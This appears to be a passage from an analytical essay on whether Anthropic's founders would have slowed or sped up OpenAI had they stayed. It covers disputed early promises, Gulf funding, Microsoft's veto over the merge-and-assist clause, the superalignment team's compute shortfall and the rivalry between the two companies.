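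At OpenAI, Anthropic's founders would still have wanted to keep the lead, since a company that falls behind loses its influence. Google had far more money than OpenAI and had invented the transformer, but it was not yet trying very hard. Defending a lead over Google would therefore have been a much weaker reason to grow than catching up with ChatGPT was for Anthropic. The desire for influence explains some of Anthropic's growth, but that explanation doesn't carry over to OpenAI. The cost of training also explains some of the growth, and it would have applied at OpenAI too.

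### Early promises

The third explanation is that the founders changed their minds. They may have kept the same aims but learned new facts about how to achieve them, or their aims may have drifted as the company grew and each compromise made the next one easier. A skeptic would say that the founders wanted a big business from the start but did not say so.

Eric Schmidt, an early investor in Anthropic, remembers being promised a "very small company". He told Big Technology that there was no revenue, market or product to examine when he invested, so he was betting on Amodei. He had expected "a very interesting research lab". He was speaking about four years later and somewhat in jest, but he had made a great deal of money from Anthropic's growth and had no obvious reason to invent a broken promise.

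The founders' early conduct matches what he remembers. They limited hiring until the Claude chatbot came out, and they put off building servers and forming a product team, which would be strange if they had secretly planned a giant business.

But "very small" could refer to staff rather than money. Amodei says that he and his colleagues had long expected training costs to reach billions of dollars, so he can hardly have promised Schmidt a cheap company. SSI, for example, is a small company with an enormous computing budget. If Amodei had something like that in mind, he changed his plan for how to pay for training but not his estimate of the cost.

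The assurances about the frontier are harder to establish. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. The AI writer mentioned earlier, who recalled talking to Amodei in late October 2022, understood that Anthropic would release only second-best models. A critic of Anthropic reported that a former FTX executive got the same impression.

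In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models available. Some people who had heard the assurances thought Amodei had gone back on his word. Several Anthropic employees replied that the company had generally tried to hold back from the frontier a couple of years earlier, but had never explicitly committed to doing so. One of its safety researchers, who had talked regularly to senior staff before he joined, said he had never heard of such a promise. He blamed an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it.

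Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Moskovitz and the writer had both spoken to Amodei directly. They may have mistaken Amodei's description of his current plans for a firm promise. He may also have let them believe what they wanted to. Moskovitz was the kind of investor who would welcome such an assurance, and the employees who deny it have an interest in protecting their company's reputation.

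Whether Amodei made a promise matters much more for judging his honesty than for judging what he wanted. Even by the employees' account, Anthropic was generally trying not to push the frontier. In October 2022 Anthropic was keeping Claude off the market, so Amodei was also acting on the plan he described. The skeptic's claim that the founders always wanted to sell as fast as possible fits this period badly.

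By 2024 Anthropic was no longer following the plan. The founders may have learned that a company with second-best models loses its business customers, which would explain the change without any shift in their aims. A gradual drift in their aims would explain it equally well, because by then Anthropic's investors and employees all benefited from having the best model. It would help to know whether anyone at Anthropic announced the change and gave a reason at the time. The employees' response to the complaints suggests that the plan simply lapsed, which looks more like drift.

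The change in policy on Gulf money is better documented, because *Wired* obtained Amodei's July 2025 message to staff. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In the message, he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar and acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

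Futurism suggests that money motivated Amodei. He sounded gloomier in a passage quoted by The American Bazaar: "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." He also warned that the hope of further investment could give the Gulf states some influence over Anthropic. He proposed finding out how much money they would provide without conditions, and refusing any conditions they asked for.

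Anthropic's circumstances had changed. Big Technology reported that the company was running out of other investors who could write larger checks. Amodei could say that he disliked Gulf money as much as ever and only needed it more, but he needed it because he had decided to stay at the frontier. When his objection to the money conflicted with that goal, he gave up the objection. Perhaps staying at the frontier had always mattered more to him, and he had not had to show it while other investors could pay.

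That last possibility is a reason to be careful with the word "drift". People often learn how much they are willing to give up for a principle only when they have to choose. The founders' preference for a small, research-heavy company seems to have been sincere in 2021, but it may never have been strong enough for them to give up their place among the leading laboratories.

If the founders changed their minds because they learned how much models cost and what customers demand, they would probably have learned the same things at OpenAI, perhaps earlier, since OpenAI began selling in 2020. If their aims drifted, they would have been exposed to the same influences at OpenAI through Microsoft and a growing list of API customers. Either way, their OpenAI would have become more commercial with time, and their original wishes would have affected the first few years most. The main complication is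 that ChatGPT's success did a lot to change the founders' plans, and OpenAI might not have released it when it did if they had been in charge.

### The same excuses for OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders can make all these arguments too, so anyone who accepts them from Anthropic has to consider them from OpenAI. When OpenAI launched its API, it gave its costs as a reason for selling. It also began as a nonprofit with no plan to sell anything, so its leaders can say that they learned what the work costs.

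That doesn't mean that each excuse is equally good on every occasion. The two companies made their most revealing decisions under different conditions.

| Decision | Competition | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sells GPT-3, June 2020 | No close rival | Microsoft has promised $1 billion |
| Anthropic holds Claude back, summer 2022 | No similar chatbot on the market | FTX has invested a reported $500 million |
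| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Rumors of a chatbot from Anthropic | Microsoft's backing continues |
| Anthropic sells Claude, March 2023 | ChatGPT is a huge success | FTX is bankrupt; Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion in 18 months |

Competition is a good excuse for Anthropic's release of Claude in March 2023, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI's release of its API in June 2020. It partly excuses OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, if rumors about Anthropic hurried that launch. Forgiving Anthropic for responding to ChatGPT but condemning OpenAI for responding to Claude would be inconsistent, although ChatGPT already had millions of users when Anthropic responded to it, and Claude might never have been released.

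The first two decisions are the most comparable, since both companies had money and neither had a competing product to respond to. OpenAI sold while Anthropic waited, which is some evidence that the founders would have been slower to sell, although Anthropic also lacked the servers and product staff to sell Claude that summer.

Cost is the excuse that OpenAI and Anthropic share most fully. Anthropic's founders thought each new generation of models would cost about ten times as much as the last, so they can't easily blame OpenAI for wanting revenue, but they could more plausibly say OpenAI didn't need it yet. GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars. A successor at ten times the price would have cost hundreds of millions, which Microsoft's $1 billion might have covered, and the generation after that would have cost billions. So OpenAI could have put off selling for perhaps one more model, provided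 Microsoft was willing to wait for a product and OpenAI's other expenses stayed modest.

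## What the founders could have changed from inside OpenAI

Anthropic's founders did not get to decide whether OpenAI used that time. In 2020 they ran much of OpenAI's research but very little of its business. Even if we knew how long they wanted to wait before selling GPT-3, we would still need to know how often they got their way.

### Who decided what in 2020

Big Technology reported that Amodei did not control releases, deployment, personnel or public statements. The table also lists what the founders did control and the results.

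| Area | The founders' position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Amodei set it with Sutskever | One very large jump to GPT-3 instead of gradual steps |
| Computing power | Amodei's project had more than half | Nearly all of it went into a bigger model |
| Policy | Clark was policy director | OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months |
| Contracts | They could ask for terms | Microsoft got a veto that Amodei opposed |
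| Release and deployment | No authority | Other executives launched the API |
| Public statements | No authority, except as authors of papers | A deliberately dull paper, then a much-publicized product |

The founders sometimes had more influence than their titles suggested. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Daniela Amodei, who led it with the researcher Alec Radford, refused. According to To Vima, Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, and she offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Altman and Brockman gave in. The founders could keep Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, off the project because it depended on them. They didn't have that leverage over the API in June 2020, when the model was finished and others could launch it without them.

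The founders had to rely on Altman to consult them honestly about business decisions. Amodei and others had complained to board members that he did not. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that, in their view, people discovered "the misdirection too late". If they were right, better arguments would not have helped, because Altman would already have decided.

Much of this evidence comes from people who left with Amodei or sympathized with him. Sutskever is a more useful witness because he thought Amodei's own demands were unfair. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed writing to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He also admitted that most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati and that he had not checked her claims with the others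 involved, so his support for the complaint rests partly on her word.

### A promise Microsoft could block

The "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter shows how a safeguard could become ineffective while Amodei was overseeing it. OpenAI said it was worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was to work out the details case by case, so it would have judged for itself whether a rival qualified.

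Amodei's top safety demand in the 2019 Microsoft deal was to preserve this clause. Altman agreed, but the contract still let Microsoft block any merger. According to the New Yorker reporting quoted in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied this until Amodei made another colleague confirm it to Altman. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

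Despite the veto, the promise still stood, and OpenAI could have stopped its own work and shared its research with the other project. But the fullest way to assist another laboratory is to merge with it, and that would now have needed permission from Microsoft, which had $1 billion at stake. The promise applied only when AGI was close, which is when Microsoft would have been least willing to agree, because its share of OpenAI's technology would have looked most valuable.

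Nobody ever tested the clause. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the commitment to step aside.

Amodei had raised his most important demand early and won the chief executive's agreement, but he learned of the veto only as the deal was closing. He stayed for another 18 months and trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's computers. He seems unlikely to have done better on a lesser demand, such as a three-month delay to the API, unless he had more power than he had in 2019. However, this account comes mainly from his own notes and recollections, and Microsoft might have refused to invest without the veto.

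### Staying as vice-presidents

Anthropic's record is least relevant to the case where the founders kept their jobs under Altman after 2020, because it shows what they do when they have the final say. What happened to other safety-minded people at OpenAI is a better guide.

Hao reports that people from the growing AI safety community refilled OpenAI's safety staff after the split, so the company still had people who shared the founders' worries. In mid-2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him the promise had never been realistic. Researchers on the team believed OpenAI was keeping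 the better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Amodei had more than half of OpenAI's computing power for building a larger model, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted. Leike wanted computing power for research with no product attached. Amodei's share therefore doesn't show that he could have used it for something Altman opposed, or that he was in a much stronger position than Leike.

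The founders also probably could not have stayed on these terms for long. They had already tried twice. In early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and soon learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him. In late 2019 Altman promoted Amodei and promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received, but within months the executives were shouting at one another. If the founders had stayed as vice-presidents, they might still have left in 2021 or 2022. OpenAI would have sold GPT-3 anyway, since it was already doing so before they left.

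### If Amodei had got his terms

Accounts differ on what Amodei asked for. Hagey and Jin mention only two requests, a direct line to the board and not having to work with Brockman. Sutskever wrote in a 2023 memo that Amodei had demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and he criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected them outright, but also that he did not know exactly what they were. He did not say when Amodei made them, so they may come from an earlier quarrel.

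Reporting to the board would have solved the problem Amodei complained about most. He could have shown the directors Microsoft's veto, or told them that OpenAI was launching a product before its safety staff were ready. The directors missed things that an executive in his position would probably have told them. According to the New Yorker, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee as she left a board meeting. Altman had spent hours briefing the board without mentioning it.

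But having information would not have given the founders authority over products. Altman would still have been chief executive, and a head of research who reports to the directors can ask them to stop a launch but can't stop it himself. A friend on the board didn't guarantee much influence either. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, was a director when OpenAI created its capped-profit arm. He objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit, but it went ahead. According to contemporaneous notes, he voted against it. The minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

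The board tried to use its full power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the attempt ended badly for the directors. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal, cited Altman's "resistance of board oversight" when testifying at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, but within days of the dismissal he signed a letter calling for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same trial.

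If Amodei had still been in charge of research and Brockman had been gone, Amodei would have been the directors' obvious choice to succeed Altman, and many researchers might have followed him. The staff revolt that restored Altman might then have failed. It might also have split OpenAI in two, three years after the split that produced Anthropic and with far more money at stake.

Anthropic's record suggests what Amodei would have taken to the directors, such as investors' rights, dangerous uses and the safeguards on a powerful model. He has fought over such issues at both companies. The record is a poor guide to whether the directors would have supported him against Altman over a launch date.

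### The founders in charge

If the founders had run OpenAI, they would have made the decisions they have since made at Anthropic, and the evidence from Anthropic would apply most directly. They could have kept GPT-3 private for a time, refused Microsoft's veto or put more of the budget into safety research. They would also have inherited OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft and to the developers building products on the API. Unlike never opening the API, closing it would have meant breaking promises to those developers.

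Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal could have put Dario Amodei at the head of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors, in which Anthropic expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

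In Dubach's version, the board offered Amodei either the chief executive's job or a merger, and he declined both, which Dubach calls the most expensive signal he could have sent that Anthropic's commitment to safety was real. That seems too generous. The job meant running a company whose employees were about to revolt, and accepting might have meant abandoning Anthropic's staff and investors, so even a man who cared only about money could have turned it down. Dubach also places the offers after Altman's reinstatement, when the job was no longer vacant, so Sutskever's sworn account is more reliable on the timing.

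If Sutskever remembers the call correctly, the founders were excited about running OpenAI even though it already had ChatGPT and a very close partnership with Microsoft. This is slight evidence that they were willing to run a commercial company, though they may have been excited because they could then slow it down. Knowing the obstacles might settle the question, but Sutskever did not know what they were.

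### Slower or faster

The founders usually tried to slow sales by arguing with colleagues. Clark estimated that they spent half their time on this, which suggests that they rarely succeeded quickly. They could also have used their control of research. Amodei could have put his best people on safety instead of on models that customers would want, or refused to train a successor to GPT-3 until OpenAI agreed to hold it back. There is no sign that he tried either. He wanted the biggest possible model as soon as possible, so he used his control of research, which was his greatest source of power, to speed the company up.

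The threat of leaving worked at least once. OpenAI dropped its 2017 "countries plan", which was to raise money from rival governments, after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser there at the time, thought Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says the plan was never serious. OpenAI had only about 60 employees then, so losing even a few would have hurt it.

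By late 2020 the same threat to leave was weaker. Altman wanted Amodei to stay badly enough to visit him at home, but did not give him what he asked for. GPT-3 was already on sale, and Radford and Sutskever were staying. The founders also had a deadline. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the rising cost of training models meant "we're on a clock" if they wanted to start a competitor. After a long campaign inside OpenAI, they would no longer have been able to afford to leave, and once others knew that, their threat would have carried little weight.

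If the founders had stayed, they could just as well have sped up sales. The forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* lists Tom Henighan and Amanda Askell, both GPT-3 paper authors, among those who left. Counting the six founders who also worked on the paper, at least eight of its 31 authors had left by early 2021. Tom Brown then spent Anthropic's first year building a training system of the kind OpenAI already had. If he had stayed, he could have spent that year on the next GPT.

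Some of the founders' safety work also made models easier to sell. Hao lists scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback among the safety projects that later brought OpenAI commercial success. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that this doesn't make a model smarter but "bridges the gap between the human and the model". Paying customers need that as much as safety researchers do. According to Hao, an enlarged GPT-2 had earlier helped to win over Bill Gates, the last person at Microsoft who doubted that it should invest in OpenAI.

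However, if Clark's estimate is right and the founders spent half their time arguing, keeping the team together might not have produced better models much sooner. Leaving freed up the time that they and OpenAI's remaining executives had spent on those arguments.

Some invented figures illustrate how these effects combine. Suppose the founders had wanted to hold back a public chatbot for 12 months after it was ready, and that keeping the team together would have made it ready 3 months sooner. As vice-presidents with a 10 percent chance of getting their way, they would have delayed it by 1.2 months on average, so OpenAI would have launched it about 1.8 months earlier than it did. If they had been in charge, with an 80 percent chance, the average delay would have been 9.6 months and the launch about 6.6 months later than it was. Their presence would have slowed OpenAI only if they had more than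 a 25 percent chance of getting their way. The founders could therefore have sped OpenAI up by staying in their old jobs, even if they wanted to slow it down.

### OpenAI without Anthropic as a rival

That calculation leaves out that Anthropic would not have existed if the vice-presidents had stayed. If a rumor about Claude did bring ChatGPT forward by about four months, removing the rumor turns their 1.8 months of acceleration into 2.2 months of delay, due more to the lack of competition than to their influence inside OpenAI.

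The effect of the rivalry is better documented in later years. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to concentrate on coding tools and business customers, where Anthropic had overtaken it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff they must not let "side quests" distract them, according to Quartz. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have put less effort into coding agents and more into its consumer products and experiments.

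If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI would still have had competitors. Google had the money and the researchers, and ChatGPT's success would have frightened its leaders even without Claude. Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3, which made Anthropic one of the few laboratories that could challenge OpenAI, and that was part of why Amazon invested $8 billion in it. Without Anthropic, Amazon might have spent more on its own models or backed a weaker newcomer such as Inflection. After ChatGPT, a newcomer with billions of dollars could also have hired people away from OpenAI. The main effect of Anthropic's absence would probably have been a year or two of less competitive pressure.

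If Anthropic's founders had taken charge of OpenAI, they might have created a different rival. Altman and Brockman would probably not have retired. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered both men jobs within three days. If they had lost control in 2020, they could have started their own company. Altman was good at raising money, and they would have had no reason to wait for the founders' OpenAI to release anything first. A cautious OpenAI would then have faced the choice Anthropic faced after ChatGPT.

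### Arguing and competing

Amodei thinks leaving was the better way to change OpenAI. He told Fridman that a successful new company, which he called a "clean experiment", changes its rivals' behavior far more than arguing with your boss does. This is his "race to the top" applied to the decision to resign. He has a personal stake in this belief, since he resigned and became very rich.

The founders may have had more influence on OpenAI as competitors than they would have had from inside, though the comparison is imperfect because the two companies differ in age, customers and investors as well as principles. In 2020 Amodei's memo on market and public-good companies did not change OpenAI's course, while Anthropic's sales in 2026 made OpenAI reorganize its priorities within weeks. The superalignment team's experience also suggests that Amodei would have been disappointed had he stayed to argue.

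In 2026, though, OpenAI copied Anthropic's choice of customers. A company copies a competitor when it loses sales or recruits to it, so it will adopt a safety practice if engineers or customers care about the practice. The commitment Amodei had ranked highest in 2019, a promise to stop competing with a safer laboratory, did not appeal to either group. OpenAI dropped that promise in the same year that a laboratory founded on safety overtook it. If anything, the promise had become harder to keep now that there was a plausible laboratory to which it could apply.

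Unlike competition, argument inside a company can stop a plan before anyone carries it out. Employees stopped the countries plan by threatening to quit. A rival company might not have heard of it until OpenAI had signed a contract with a government.

Delaying a release is the hardest practice to spread by example. When Anthropic kept Claude off the market in 2022, OpenAI had no commercial reason to wait too, since it stood to gain from launching first.
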